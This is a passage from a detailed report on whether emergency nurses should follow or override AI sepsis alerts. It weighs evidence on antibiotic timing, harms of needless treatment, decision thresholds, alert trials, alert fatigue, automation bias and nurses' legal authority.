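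*Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups* (Gross, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) cites that trial, and some of the paper's own patients are much like those whose alerts a nurse might dispute. The study used COMPOSER and a second model, which predicts shock, to sort 34,087 emergency patients at two California health systems. Clinicians already suspected sepsis in all of them, and none was yet in shock. In the lowest-risk group, where sepsis was possible but shock unlikely, 13 to 15 percent turned out to have sepsis and 2 to 3 percent died or went into hospice care. Antibiotics within an hour had no clear benefit for this group.

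The finding of "no clear benefit" is only weak evidence that early treatment doesn't help. At the San Diego site, only 396 of these patients got antibiotics in the first hour and four of them died, so the data are compatible with early treatment being anything from slightly harmful to very helpful. At the Irvine site, the odds of dying were about half as high for patients treated after three hours as for those treated sooner, probably because sicker patients were treated first. For patients whose sepsis was probable, treatment within an hour was associated with fewer deaths in San Diego, but the Irvine result was inconclusive.

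For a septic patient who isn't in shock, an hour or two of delay raises the risk of death by somewhere between almost nothing and Liu's 0.4 percentage points an hour. A longer delay is more worrying, even on Pak's figures. A nurse who doubts an alert and checks the patient again in half an hour risks a short delay. If she dismisses it and nobody reconsiders, the delay could run past six hours.

### How many treated patients have no infection

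Clinicians often treat suspected sepsis in people who turn out to have something else. Three studies reviewed emergency patients' charts afterwards to see how many had a bacterial infection. *Presence of bacterial infection and duration of antibiotic therapy* (2014) covered patients from a standardized screening program. *A case–control study evaluating the unnecessary use of intravenous broad-spectrum antibiotics* (Bae, Smith and Monogue, 2022) covered patients at a Dallas hospital, and *Likelihood of Bacterial Infection in Immunocompromised Patients Treated With IV Antibiotics* (Gupta, Millham and colleagues, 2026) covered patients at nine hospitals in Massachusetts.

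| Study | Patients treated | No confirmed or likely bacterial infection |
|---|---|---|
| *Presence of bacterial infection* | 269 | 29% |
| Bae and colleagues | 218 | 36% |
| Gupta and colleagues, normal immunity | 164 | 41% |
| Gupta and colleagues, weakened immunity | 186 | 51% |

These percentages aren't rates of sepsis. Viruses and fungi can also cause sepsis, so some patients in the last column may have been septic. Some of the bacterial infections wouldn't have counted as sepsis but may still have needed antibiotics.

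Clinicians had also chosen to treat all of these patients. When the nurse doubts the alert, a much higher share of treatment would be needless, about 96 percent in the worked example.

### What the antibiotics do

A needless course of antibiotics can cause allergic reactions and organ damage. It can also disturb the gut bacteria enough to allow infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, which causes severe diarrhea. In the Dallas study, 7 of the 218 patients had a *C. difficile* infection within 90 days and 6 had an infection with a drug-resistant organism, about 3 percent each. Bae and colleagues couldn't tell whether the antibiotics caused these infections because they had no untreated patients for comparison. They found no cases of acute kidney injury.

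The harm from unneeded antibiotics depends heavily on whether someone stops them. *Presence of bacterial infection and duration of antibiotic therapy* reported that patients with no sign of bacterial disease still got antibiotics for a median of seven days. In Dallas, the median course in the hospital was one day, but 45 percent of the patients without an infection went home with more antibiotics. An alert that prompts one dose may therefore lead to a week of treatment.

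Unnecessary antibiotics also harm future patients by promoting resistance. *Trends in Empiric Broad-Spectrum Antibiotic Use for Suspected Community-Onset Sepsis* covers 6.3 million adults admitted to 241 American hospitals between 2017 and 2021. Half of the powerful antibiotics it tracked went to people with suspected sepsis that began outside the hospital. Laboratories found resistant organisms in only 9.5 percent of the suspected cases treated with these drugs.

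Patients with proven sepsis also often receive broader antibiotics than they need, and patients without sepsis don't need these drugs at all. Rhee, Kadri and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence of Antibiotic-Resistant Pathogens in Culture-Proven Sepsis*, found that 67 percent of 17,430 patients received broad-spectrum drugs. About 14 percent had a resistant organism from one of the two main classes of bacteria, and 13 percent had one from the other.

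### False cultures, excess fluid and the wrong diagnosis

Drawing blood for a culture does little direct harm, but bacteria from the skin can contaminate the sample. In Gupta and colleagues' study, 59 of the 350 patients had a positive blood culture, and reviewers judged that 19 of these didn't show a true infection. These false positives made up a third of the positive results and affected about 5 percent of everyone treated. Among patients with normal immunity, nearly half of the positive results were false (12 of 27). A false positive can keep a healthy patient on antibiotics for days, because staff can't safely assume that bacteria in the blood came from the skin.

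The evidence for giving fluid quickly is weaker than the evidence for giving antibiotics quickly. Seymour and colleagues studied 26,978 patients with low blood pressure or high lactate and found no link between death and how long staff took to finish the first large dose of fluid (30 milliliters per kilogram). They warn against abandoning early fluid because of this result. Sicker patients get fluid sooner, which could hide a benefit of giving it early.

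CLOVERS, an American trial published in 2023, randomized 1,563 patients whose blood pressure was still low after one to three liters of fluid. They got either more fluid or less fluid with earlier use of drugs that raise blood pressure. By day 90, 14.9 percent of those assigned more fluid and 14.0 percent of those assigned less had died before going home, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Everyone in the trial had already had at least a liter, so the results don't show whether a nurse should give the first dose to a flagged patient whose blood pressure is normal.

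Fluid is most dangerous when a patient who triggers the alert has another illness instead of sepsis. Among Gupta and colleagues' patients with normal immunity and no likely bacterial infection, about 20 percent had heart disease or too much fluid in the body, the most common alternative. Someone breathless from heart failure can have the fast pulse and fast breathing that trigger a sepsis screen, and two more liters of fluid could make the breathing much worse. Another 9 percent had too little fluid, so the sepsis pathway might have helped them even though they probably didn't have sepsis.

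In patients with weakened immunity, the alternative diagnoses included viral infections, advancing cancer and reactions to chemotherapy. These need different treatment, which a sepsis label can delay if staff stop looking for other causes.

### What it costs everyone else

A nurse who is starting an infusion can't check another patient at the same time. Liu and colleagues warn that pressure to give antibiotics quickly may take attention from other urgent patients, although they didn't measure the effect. They point to an earlier attempt to publish how quickly hospitals gave antibiotics for pneumonia. Critics objected that the measure encouraged antibiotic overuse, among other problems, and its sponsors withdrew it.

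The size of the effect depends on the task. Suppose the full pathway takes 40 minutes of a nurse's time and a repeat set of vital signs takes five. In the worked example, 102 patients per 1,000 triggered an alert but did not have sepsis, and their nurses did not suspect it. Running the pathway on all of them would take 68 hours of nursing time, while repeating their vital signs would take eight and a half. Nurses would have that much less time for waiting patients, one of whom may be septic without having triggered an alert.

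### The action threshold

In 1975, the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a rule for deciding when a disease is likely enough to treat. The rule compares H, the harm of treating a patient who doesn't have the disease, with B, the benefit of treating one who does, after subtracting any side effects.

If the chance of sepsis is p, then acting brings an expected benefit of p × B and an expected harm of (1 − p) × H. Acting is worthwhile when the benefit is larger:

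p × B > (1 − p) × H, which rearranges to p > H ÷ (H + B)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. It is 50 percent if H and B are equal, and 10 percent if B is nine times H. Only the ratio matters, so H and B can be in any unit as long as it's the same one.

In the example below, one unit is one death per 10,000 patients, or other harm that is equally bad in total. Suppose ignoring the alert would delay a septic patient's antibiotics by three hours. Using Liu's figure of 0.4 percentage points of added mortality per hour of delay, treating at once would prevent 120 deaths per 10,000 septic patients, so B is 120.

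For H, suppose that a needless course of antibiotics gives 1 patient in 100 a *C. difficile* infection, and that each infection is a tenth as bad as a death. That comes to 10 units, and we can add another 10 for allergic reactions, other side effects and resistance.

A test helps a septic patient only if it reveals the sepsis and speeds up treatment. In the table, repeating vital signs is assumed to recover a third of the 120 units, a lactate test half and a physician's review two thirds. The harms of these steps are mostly discomfort, staff time and false positives that lead to unnecessary treatment. The benefit listed for fluid is modest because the patient in this example isn't in shock. All these values are illustrative, and nobody has measured most of them.

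| Action | H | B | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat vital signs | 0.2 | 40 | 0.5% |
| Lactate test | 1 | 60 | 1.6% |
| Physician review | 2 | 80 | 2.4% |
| Antibiotics | 20 | 120 | 14% |
| Large fluid dose | 15 | 30 | 33% |

At a 4 percent chance of sepsis, the first three actions are worthwhile and the last two aren't. If the chance is nearer 1 percent, which is also plausible for a first alert, only repeating the vital signs is worthwhile. Even when a nurse is right that the patient probably isn't septic, and right to refuse antibiotics for that reason, it can still be a mistake to do nothing.

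If a hospital attaches the whole pathway to the alert, a single threshold replaces all five. The harms add up to about 38. The total benefit is 150, because the tests add no separate benefit when everyone gets treated anyway. That puts the threshold for the package at about 20 percent. A patient with a 25 percent chance of sepsis would therefore get the large fluid dose, even though 25 percent is below the threshold for the fluid alone.

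The table also values each action as if it were the only one available, which it isn't in a real department. If a prompt physician review would recover 80 of the 120 units, antibiotics started before the review add only the other 40, and the threshold for giving them immediately rises to 33 percent. If nobody will look at the patient again for eight hours, and each hour of delay does the same harm, B becomes 320 and the threshold falls to 6 percent. Holding off on antibiotics is therefore more reasonable when the patient will reliably be rechecked.

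### How far the answer moves

The threshold for giving antibiotics is sensitive to the benefit and harm assumed. In the next table, the lowest benefit is for a patient in whom a short delay hardly matters, as Pak's results suggest for sepsis without shock. The highest is for a patient in shock who would otherwise wait three hours, at Liu's 1.8 percentage points an hour. The lowest harm might apply to a patient who gets a single dose before antibiotics are stopped the next day, and the highest to one who gets a long course while the real illness goes unnoticed.

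| Threshold for antibiotics | B = 30 | B = 120 | B = 540 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H = 5 | 14% | 4% | 0.9% |
| H = 20 | 40% | 14% | 4% |
| H = 60 | 67% | 33% | 10% |

The formula's thresholds for giving antibiotics range from 1 to 67 percent, so a nurse can't get the correct threshold from it but can see which facts would change the decision. A 4 percent chance is well below the threshold in most of the table, but it's about enough if the patient is in shock, or if staff will stop the drugs as soon as the tests come back negative.

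The case for repeating vital signs is less sensitive to errors in the estimates. The threshold rises to 2.4 percent if the harm is five times what the first table assumes, or to 2 percent if the benefit is only a quarter as large. Both figures are still below 4 percent, but the two changes together would raise the threshold to about 9 percent. At a 1 percent chance of sepsis, a smaller error could change the decision, and a very busy department might reasonably put another patient first.

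### Shock, weak immunity and frailty

Shock changes the decision more than anything else about the patient. The studies consistently show that every hour of delay matters when a patient is in shock, and the benefit in the example rises from 120 to 540. The chance of sepsis is also likely to be higher than 4 percent, because infection is a common cause of shock. A nurse who thinks that bleeding or a heart attack explains a very low blood pressure may be right, but she needs much stronger evidence before anyone withholds antibiotics.

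A mistake can also do more harm to a patient with weakened immunity, though the evidence on antibiotic timing is mixed. Neutropenia, a shortage of the white cells that fight bacteria, is common after chemotherapy. *Timing of antibiotic initiation in sepsis and neutropenic fever*, a 2025 review, found five studies of septic patients with neutropenia, three of which linked later antibiotics to more deaths. One of the five recorded only six deaths within 30 days among 160 patients, too few to show an effect on mortality.

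In Gupta and colleagues' study, patients with weakened immunity were no more likely than others to have a bacterial infection, but 7.5 percent of them died in the hospital, compared with 3.7 percent of the others. If their higher risk of death doubled the benefit of prompt antibiotics, the threshold in the example would fall from 14 to about 8 percent.

Beebe objected to a blood draw, not antibiotics, for a patient with leukemia. Suppose the risk of infection from the needle made the draw five times as harmful as an ordinary lactate test. The threshold for drawing blood would then be about 8 percent, or 4 percent if his weak immunity also doubled the benefit. On those numbers the draw was a close call, and neither Beebe's reluctance nor the protocol was unreasonable.

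An old, frail patient is more likely to die of untreated sepsis, but also more likely to get *C. difficile* or a drug reaction from treatment. If H and B both double, the threshold stays the same. It would be a mistake to treat every frail patient just in case, or to withhold treatment because it is hard on them, without asking which risk has grown more.

Kidney and heart failure can lower the threshold for giving antibiotics and raise the threshold for giving fluid. Seymour and colleagues found that each hour's delay in cultures, lactate and antibiotics was associated with 6 percent higher odds of death in patients on dialysis and in those with heart failure, compared with 4 percent overall. The difference could be due to chance, but it is no reason to delay these patients' antibiotics. If kidney failure triples the harm of the large fluid dose, the threshold for giving it in the example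 rises from 33 to 60 percent. A nurse in Hart's position could therefore ask for earlier antibiotics and less fluid without contradiction.

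## What happens when clinicians follow or dismiss alerts?

The thresholds above are based on the assumption that acting on an alert gets a septic patient treated sooner. That depends on the staff as much as the software, and most research on these systems doesn't measure it. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies of machine-learning alerts and found that only three had measured real-world outcomes. The other eight covered how researchers built the models and how well the models predicted sepsis.

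There is more evidence if older and simpler alerts are included. *From AUC to Action* (Kshatri, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 22 emergency department studies with 19,580 patients, in which the risk of death was 19 percent lower with an alert system. But the studies differed in design, type of alert and what else the hospitals changed at the same time, so the average is weak evidence about any particular product.

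### Fewer deaths in San Diego

Two emergency departments at UC San Diego began using the COMPOSER alert in December 2022. It appears when a nurse opens a flagged patient's chart, and the nurse can answer that they suspect no infection, that sepsis treatment is already in progress, or that they will notify a physician immediately. Boussina and colleagues compared 1,152 septic patients from the 145 days after the launch with 5,065 from the 705 days before it.

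The alert reportedly lowered the death rate among septic patients by 1.9 percentage points, saving 22 lives. The observed death rate fell by only 0.8 points, from 10.3 percent before the alert to 9.5 percent after it. The other 1.1 points come from a statistical forecast, based on the earlier data, that the death rate would have risen to 11.4 percent without the alert. Some adjustment makes sense because septic patients tend to do worse in winter and the alert ran from December to April, but more than half of the reported benefit depends on that forecast.

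The alert fired about 235 times a month, or roughly 1,120 times in all. At the 20 percent PPV found in earlier testing, about 225 of those alerts were for septic patients, of whom about 26 would have died at the forecast death rate. To save 22 lives directly, the alerts would have had to prevent nearly all of those deaths. The real PPV may have been higher, and Boussina and colleagues speculate that the alert made staff more aware of sepsis in general, which could have helped patients who never triggered it. But their confidence interval for the reduction in deaths runs from 0.3 to 3.5 percentage points, and a figure near the low end, equivalent to three or four lives, is more plausible.

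A change in who counted as septic could also have lowered the death rate. The study's definition required a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics, so an alert that prompts more treatment can add milder cases to the count. The number of septic patients rose from 7.2 to 7.9 a day. If the extra patients were mildly ill and none of them died, that alone would have cut the death rate from 10.3 to 9.3 percent without saving anyone. This assumption is extreme, since patients' organ function and lactate were about the same in both periods, and winter probably caused some of the increase.

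The fall in deaths was statistically significant at the safety-net hospital but not at the other site. Care improved somewhat. The share of patients who got all the recommended steps on time was 53.4 percent, against a forecast of 48.4 percent, and the share who got timely antibiotics rose by nearly two percentage points. The study didn't measure what happened to flagged patients who turned out not to have sepsis, so it can't show how the alert may have harmed them.

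### Randomized trials

MetroHealth in Cleveland ran a randomized trial of Epic's original sepsis model in its emergency department. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, reports the results for 598 patients with sepsis. For 285 patients, the record showed a sepsis flag and the system automatically notified a pharmacist, while the other 313 got standard care. The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours in the flag group and 3.0 hours with standard care. Patients in the flag group also spent more days alive and out of the hospital over the next four weeks, with a median of 24.1 days against 22.5.

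This is some of the best evidence that a sepsis alert can help in an emergency department. But the trial tested the flag together with a pharmacist's involvement, so it can't show how much the flag would have done alone. A pharmacist who knows about the patient can prepare the drug and call the physician. Boussina and colleagues note that their study was small and single-center. The gain of 1.6 days also looks large for antibiotics given 42 minutes earlier. On Liu's figure for patients without shock, that difference would lower the death rate by only about 0.3 percentage points.

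The same review describes a trial at a Thai teaching hospital, with 256 septic patients in the alert group and 318 in the control group. The alert cut the median time to antibiotics only from 50 minutes to 46, but it halved the share of patients who had not received antibiotics within three hours, from 11 percent to 5.5 percent. The alert seems to have mattered most for the few patients whom staff would otherwise have treated late.

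The largest trial, SCREEN, took place on hospital wards. Its protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, describes a simple alert based on the quick SOFA, a short bedside score. The alert went to the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the medical team, and both the nurse and the physician had to acknowledge it. The software ran on all 45 wards from the start, but staff couldn't see its alerts at first. Every two months, researchers turned the alerts on for five more wards, in random order.

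The results appeared in *JAMA* in 2025 and covered about 60,000 patients. After statistical adjustment, patients on wards with visible alerts were about 15 percent less likely to die in the hospital within 90 days. The adjustment matters because this trial design concentrates visible alerts in the later months, when other things may have changed too. *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* notes that some wards took on COVID-19 patients partway through. SCREEN is still strong evidence that telling staff about possible sepsis can save lives, even when a crude rule triggers the alert. It is weaker evidence for triage, where a nurse is already assessing the patient when the alert arrives, than for wards, where hours can pass between checks.

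Simpler studies can give badly misleading results if they ignore trends over time. *Digital innovation in healthcare* used the records of 718,000 patients at four English hospital groups (NHS Trusts) between 2010 and 2020. Before any adjustment, the odds of death had fallen by 5 to 12 percent at all four. After the researchers adjusted for trends that predated the screening tools, the fall was significant at only two of the three Trusts that had introduced one.

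### Why fast confirmation isn't a fair test

The most widely quoted result comes from TREWS, a system developed at Johns Hopkins. In a 2022 study, its developers monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals and analyzed the 6,877 patients with sepsis whose alerts fired before they received antibiotics. When a physician or other provider confirmed the alert within three hours, the patient's adjusted risk of dying in the hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower than when nobody did. Medical Xpress (2022) reports a difference of 4.5 points for patients whom the software also marked as high risk, and notes that several of the researchers had financial ties to the company that sells the system.

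Nobody in this study assigned patients to a fast or a slow response, although *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls it a trial. Clinicians decided which alerts to confirm, and their reasons may also have affected who died. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* gives the example of an overwhelmed care team. Staff who are too busy to open an alert for three hours are probably too busy for much else, and the patient may do worse regardless of the alert. Kshatri suggests that clinicians may confirm alerts faster when a patient's condition makes the next step obvious.

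At the TREWS hospitals, clinicians were more likely to dismiss an alert on a septic patient if the case was complex or the symptoms were unusual. Such patients may already have a higher risk of death, as those with vague complaints did in Stockholm. The invented example below shows how this could produce a gap in deaths between patients with dismissed alerts and those with confirmed alerts, even if confirming an alert had no effect. In the example, 700 of 1,000 septic patients have clear signs of infection and 300 have vague ones.

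| | Confirmed within 3 hours | Not confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Clear signs (10% die) | 560 patients, 56 deaths | 140 patients, 14 deaths |
| Vague signs (20% die) | 120 patients, 24 deaths | 180 patients, 36 deaths |
| All | 680 patients, 11.8% die | 320 patients, 15.6% die |

The death rate is nearly four percentage points lower in the confirmed group, though each kind of patient has the same death rate in both columns. The TREWS researchers did adjust for how patients presented and how sick they were, which removes this kind of bias as far as the records capture it. As with antibiotic timing, bias could also make a fast response look less helpful than it is, if clinicians respond fastest to the patients who look worst.

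*Transforming sepsis management* (Papareddy, Jessurun Lobo and colleagues, 2025) points out that the study had no group of patients without TREWS, and that critics have objected to its exclusion of false alerts. Everyone in the comparison had sepsis, so "not confirmed" always meant a missed or late diagnosis. The comparison leaves out patients whose alerts clinicians correctly dismissed. The study suggests that septic patients do worse when nobody confirms the alert, but a nurse who disagrees with an alert doesn't know whether her patient is septic.

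### How a mostly wrong alert can still help

MetroHealth's trial used the same version of Epic's model as Houston, where only 7.6 percent of flagged patients developed sepsis in the next six hours. The two findings are compatible because alerts can be useful even if most are false, as long as they sometimes lead staff to a septic patient sooner and the false alarms cause little harm or extra work.

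Alerts impose little burden if staff respond by repeating the vital signs, but a heavy one if every alert starts the full sepsis pathway. Kshatri argues that an alert with modest accuracy may be useful if it fires rarely, comes before clinicians suspect sepsis and reliably leads to action.

A fall in deaths doesn't show that a nurse should follow any particular alert, because it averages the effects of a few alerts that made a large difference, many that made none and perhaps some that did harm. A hospital could lower its death rate with an alert system and lower it further by letting nurses reject alerts that are clearly wrong.

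The best-known results come from hospitals where staff filtered the alerts and could reject them. Nurses in San Diego could answer "no infection suspected," and Boussina and colleagues say they deliberately let the nurse decide whether to involve a physician. Clinicians using TREWS confirmed fewer than four in ten of the alerts they evaluated. The trials compared having an alert with not having one. None tested a rule that staff must carry out the whole pathway after every alert, so a hospital with such a rule can't cite these results as evidence for it.

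### How often clinicians say no

The most complete figures on dismissals come from the same five TREWS hospitals. They cover physicians and other providers who can diagnose and prescribe, not triage nurses, and include wards as well as emergency departments.

The system produced alerts in about 31,700 patient visits, and clinicians recorded an evaluation in 89 percent of them. They evaluated 53 percent within an hour and 73 percent within three. Of the 28,243 patients they evaluated, they recorded that 10,644 (38 percent) had sepsis at the time, and they did not confirm the alerts for the other 17,600 or so.

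It's harder to say how many of those dismissals were right, but at least 54 percent were correct by the researchers' later definition of sepsis. That figure assumes clinicians dismissed all 8,033 flagged patients who met the definition. The true share must be higher, because clinicians surely confirmed many of those patients. Clinicians also confirmed sepsis in about 2,600 more patients than met the definition, so at least a quarter of their confirmations were wrong by that standard.

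But a high success rate on dismissals is weak evidence of skill. Only about a quarter of the flagged patients had sepsis, so a clinician who dismissed alerts at random would have been right about three times out of four. Stronger evidence would be a much lower rate of sepsis among patients whose alerts clinicians dismiss than among those whose alerts they confirm. A hospital that stores its staff's responses could compare these rates, including for nurses separately.

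In the TREWS research, provider-related factors had the strongest link of any examined to whether someone acted on an alert. This suggests that the same patient with the same alert might get a full workup from one clinician and nothing from another. Experience may explain some of that variation, and habit probably explains some too.

The San Diego study is the best source on how nurses respond to alerts. Nurses said they would notify the physician immediately for about 55 percent of COMPOSER alerts and closed 5.9 percent without answering. For the remaining 39 percent or so, they answered either "no infection suspected" or "treatment already in progress," so they rejected fewer than four in ten alerts. If the PPV really was about 20 percent, many of the alerts they passed on to physicians were false. Nurses shouldn't be faulted for this, because they could not have known which alerts were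 false and messaging a physician takes little effort.

Boussina and colleagues estimate that an 80-year-old septic man with a typical set of other illnesses would receive antibiotics 14.5 hours after triage if the nurse answered the alert with "no infection suspected," compared with 7.7 hours if she answered that she would notify the physician. The answer can't have caused the whole difference, because the patients in whom nurses suspected no infection were presumably the ones whose sepsis was hardest to see. But it may have caused some of it, since a "no" muted the alert for eight hours and gave the physician no reason to take another look.

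Septic patients waited longest when the nurse closed the alert without answering it, by about another 13 hours according to the same estimate. That figure is very imprecise (the confidence interval runs from roughly zero to 27 hours), and such cases were rare. Still, it fits the idea that considering an alert and rejecting it is different from never really reading it.

### Alert fatigue

People who receive many false alarms start to ignore all alarms, which hospital staff call alert fatigue. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13 percent of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023. It attributes the low rate to workload as well as to the model's errors.

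A nurse who clicks away an alert while looking for a potassium result hasn't made a judgment about sepsis, so the 87 percent figure doesn't measure how often staff disagreed with the alerts. But her click and a considered rejection may look the same in the hospital's data. If managers count both as overrides, they will misjudge how often nurses disagree with the software.

Alert fatigue is hard to cure by telling people to pay attention, because ignoring alerts that are usually wrong is a sensible way to save time. The San Diego hospitals limited the number of alerts instead. Their two departments see about 100,000 patients a year, and COMPOSER fired for fewer than 3 in 100 visits, or 1.65 times per nurse per month. In Massachusetts, Epic's version 2 would have flagged one in five encounters at the threshold that caught 82 percent of septic patients.

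Several things could explain why so few alerts went unanswered. COMPOSER doesn't alert anyone once staff have started sepsis treatment. It also withholds a prediction and marks the case "indeterminate" if the patient's data look too unlike the data it learned from. Its developers had reported that this cut false alarms by 75 percent. Before the launch, they surveyed the nurses and had physicians review silent alerts as they came in, and afterwards they gave the nurses frequent feedback. Novelty may also have played a part, since the study followed the nurses for only five months.

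### When the software misleads people

Fatigue leads staff to ignore good alerts. Automation bias is the opposite problem, in which people accept a machine's output against their own evidence.

The most relevant experiment is by Dane Morey and colleagues at Ohio State University, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. The participants were 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* says most of the students were undergraduates and describes the task as remote monitoring. Each participant reviewed ten real intensive care cases from old records and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. They saw only the patient's data for some cases, and for others they also saw an AI prediction of how likely an emergency was, annotations highlighting the relevant vital signs, or both.

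*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the researchers' own commentary on their results, reports that participants did 53 to 67 percent better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120 percent worse when they were most misleading.

The percentages describe how well participants told emergencies from non-emergencies. Suppose that without AI they rated their concern at an average of 7 for emergencies and 4 for other patients. A 53 percent improvement would widen that three-point gap to about 4.6. A 100 percent loss would close it, leaving participants equally worried about everyone, and a 120 percent loss would reverse it, leaving them slightly more worried about the patients who were fine. With the most misleading predictions, participants either lost nearly all of their ability to tell the two groups apart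 or got them backwards.

The commentary says the algorithm did poorly on some cases that nurses handled easily without it, and that participants made mistakes on those same cases once they saw its prediction. It also says they hadn't simply stopped trying. They couldn't reliably tell when the algorithm was wrong, and its prediction seemed to change how they thought about the patient.

These are results for the extremes, and a typical prediction would have a smaller effect. Nearly all participants were students, and none could look at the patient, ask a question or feel whether the skin was cold. A triage nurse can do all of that, which should make her harder to mislead, but she also has less time. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* reports that earlier reviews have linked automation bias mainly to complex tasks, mental workload and the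 effort needed to check the machine's answer. Possible sepsis in a crowded emergency department involves all three. The fear of discipline that Beebe described can also push a nurse to follow an alert, but unlike automation bias, it can do so even when she believes the alert is wrong.

A nurse who disagrees with an alert has so far resisted this influence. That may make her disagreement more credible than an average opinion, though she may also be someone who dismisses every sepsis alert. She has good reason to change her mind if she repeats the vital signs and finds a falling blood pressure. But if she has learned nothing new and only feels less sure after seeing the alert, her agreement adds no evidence. The physician will then hear that the nurse also suspects sepsis, even though her suspicion comes only from the alert.

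### Do explanations help?

Many alerts include reasons so that clinicians can judge whether the software was right to flag a patient. The evidence that this helps is poor. In the Ohio State experiment, adding the annotations to the AI predictions made no significant difference, so people who could see the relevant data were still misled. Annotations without a prediction shifted participants' judgments in the same way as the predictions, but less strongly.

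*Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy* (Solan, 2026) describes a randomized trial in junior medical students. Misleading AI-written explanations made their diagnoses significantly less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. Novices are probably the easiest to mislead because they know too little to spot a bad argument, so the harm may be smaller in experienced nurses.

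Even an accurate explanation covers only the data the software used, so it leaves out anything the software didn't have. It can point a nurse to a result she hadn't seen, but how convincing it sounds is a poor guide to whether the patient is septic. Boussina and colleagues didn't test COMPOSER without its list of reasons, so their study doesn't show whether the reasons helped.

Another proposal is for clinicians to record their own judgment before they see the software's. No trial seems to have tested this with nurses and sepsis alerts. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tried it in 2022 with 19 veterinary radiologists, who read X-rays with help from an AI system. Those who entered a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

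If that applies to nurses, writing down "not septic" before the alert appears would protect a correct judgment but also entrench a mistaken one. The second finding is more worrying, since a second opinion is an easy way to catch the mistake. Recording the judgment first would still help the hospital by showing what nurses thought before the software influenced them, but it isn't clear that it would improve any individual decision.

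### Filtering out the false alarms

If people can't easily tell good alerts from bad ones, developers could try to make the software send fewer bad ones. COMPOSER-LLM, the newer version of COMPOSER, uses a language model for this purpose. In uncertain cases, the model weighs 19 possible diagnoses against the patient's record, according to *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*. These include severe sepsis and conditions that resemble it, such as heart failure, a blood clot in the lungs, internal bleeding and alcohol withdrawal.

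Papareddy and colleagues put the newer version's positive predictive value (PPV) at 32 to 36 percent and its sensitivity at 68 to 72 percent in an early pilot. The original had a PPV of 20 percent at 80 percent sensitivity. If both sets of figures applied to the same 100 septic patients, the original would catch 80 of them with about 320 false alarms, and the newer version would catch about 70 with about 135. The figures come from different tests, so this is only a rough guide to the trade-off between false alarms and missed cases.

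A filter that works would also change how a nurse should interpret a disagreement with an alert. Heart failure is one of the conditions in which a false sepsis alert can do the most harm, because the fluids given for sepsis can make it worse, and a nurse might recognize it. If the software already removes most false alerts for patients with heart failure, a nurse who thinks a flagged patient has it should be somewhat slower to assume that the software missed that possibility.

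Patients the filter removes are also at some risk, because staff may take the lack of an alert as a sign that the patient is well. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested the effect of withholding an AI model's doubtful predictions. It randomly assigned 259 clinicians, nearly all in hospital medicine, to see the model's inaccurate predictions about patients with acute respiratory failure or to have them withheld. Seeing the inaccurate predictions made the clinicians' treatment decisions worse. Withholding them recovered part of the lost accuracy, bringing it back up to 55 percent.

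But when the software gave no prediction, clinicians were more likely to fail to treat a patient who needed treatment than when they worked without AI. This happened only among clinicians who had never used AI in their practice. The same could happen with sepsis if a nurse who is used to seeing alerts becomes less watchful with patients who don't trigger one.

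## May a nurse override the alert, and who answers for the result?

Overriding an alert can mean declining to start a protocol, refusing an order that seems unsafe, or deciding that the patient doesn't have sepsis. A registered nurse usually has some authority to decline a protocol and a duty to question an unsafe order. Ruling out sepsis is a medical diagnosis, which usually must be made by a physician or another clinician licensed to diagnose.

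### Declining, refusing and ruling out

A nurse-initiated protocol is a set of standing orders that physicians have approved in advance. American hospitals that take Medicare patients may use such orders only if their medical staff and their nursing and pharmacy leaders have approved them. A practitioner responsible for the patient must sign the orders promptly after a nurse uses them. California's Nursing Practice Act lets a registered nurse judge whether a patient's signs are abnormal and then report them, refer the patient or act under "standardized procedures," which a hospital's administrators, physicians and nurses write together.

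A nurse's freedom to decline therefore depends on the protocol's wording. If it requires her to draw cultures when an alert fires and she suspects infection, she can skip them for a patient she thinks has no infection and still follow the protocol. If it requires cultures after every alert, skipping them departs from an approved order, and she needs to tell someone who can change it. British hospitals have a similar arrangement for medicines, called a patient group direction. A doctor and a pharmacist sign it, but the nurse using it must decide for herself whether the patient meets its criteria.

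The duty to question an unsafe order is clearer. The Texas Board of Nursing's standards of practice require a nurse to clarify any order she has reason to believe is inaccurate, ineffective or contraindicated. If she decides not to carry it out, she must notify the practitioner who gave it. In the United Kingdom, the Nursing and Midwifery Council's *Code* (2018) holds nurses accountable for their own work and requires them to refer patients promptly to another practitioner when they need treatment. Under either set of rules, if Hart believed the fluid would harm his patient, he could not have defended giving it by pointing to the alert, but he would also have broken the rules if he had refused and told nobody.

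Ruling out sepsis is different from doubting an alert because it ends the search for sepsis. Federal law requires American emergency departments to give every patient who asks for care a medical screening examination, and regulators don't count triage as one. A triage nurse can record that she doubts the alert, but the patient still needs that examination. Nurse practitioners in the United States and some specially qualified nurses in Britain can diagnose and prescribe, so whether a nurse may rule out sepsis depends more on her license and role than on the title "nurse."

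### What hospitals say and what nurses report

UC Davis told the Wall Street Journal that "the ultimate decision-making authority resides with the human physicians and nurses," according to Becker's Hospital Review. Kaiser Permanente told Scientific American that decisions remain with its care teams. Nurses' unions give a different account of who decides in practice.

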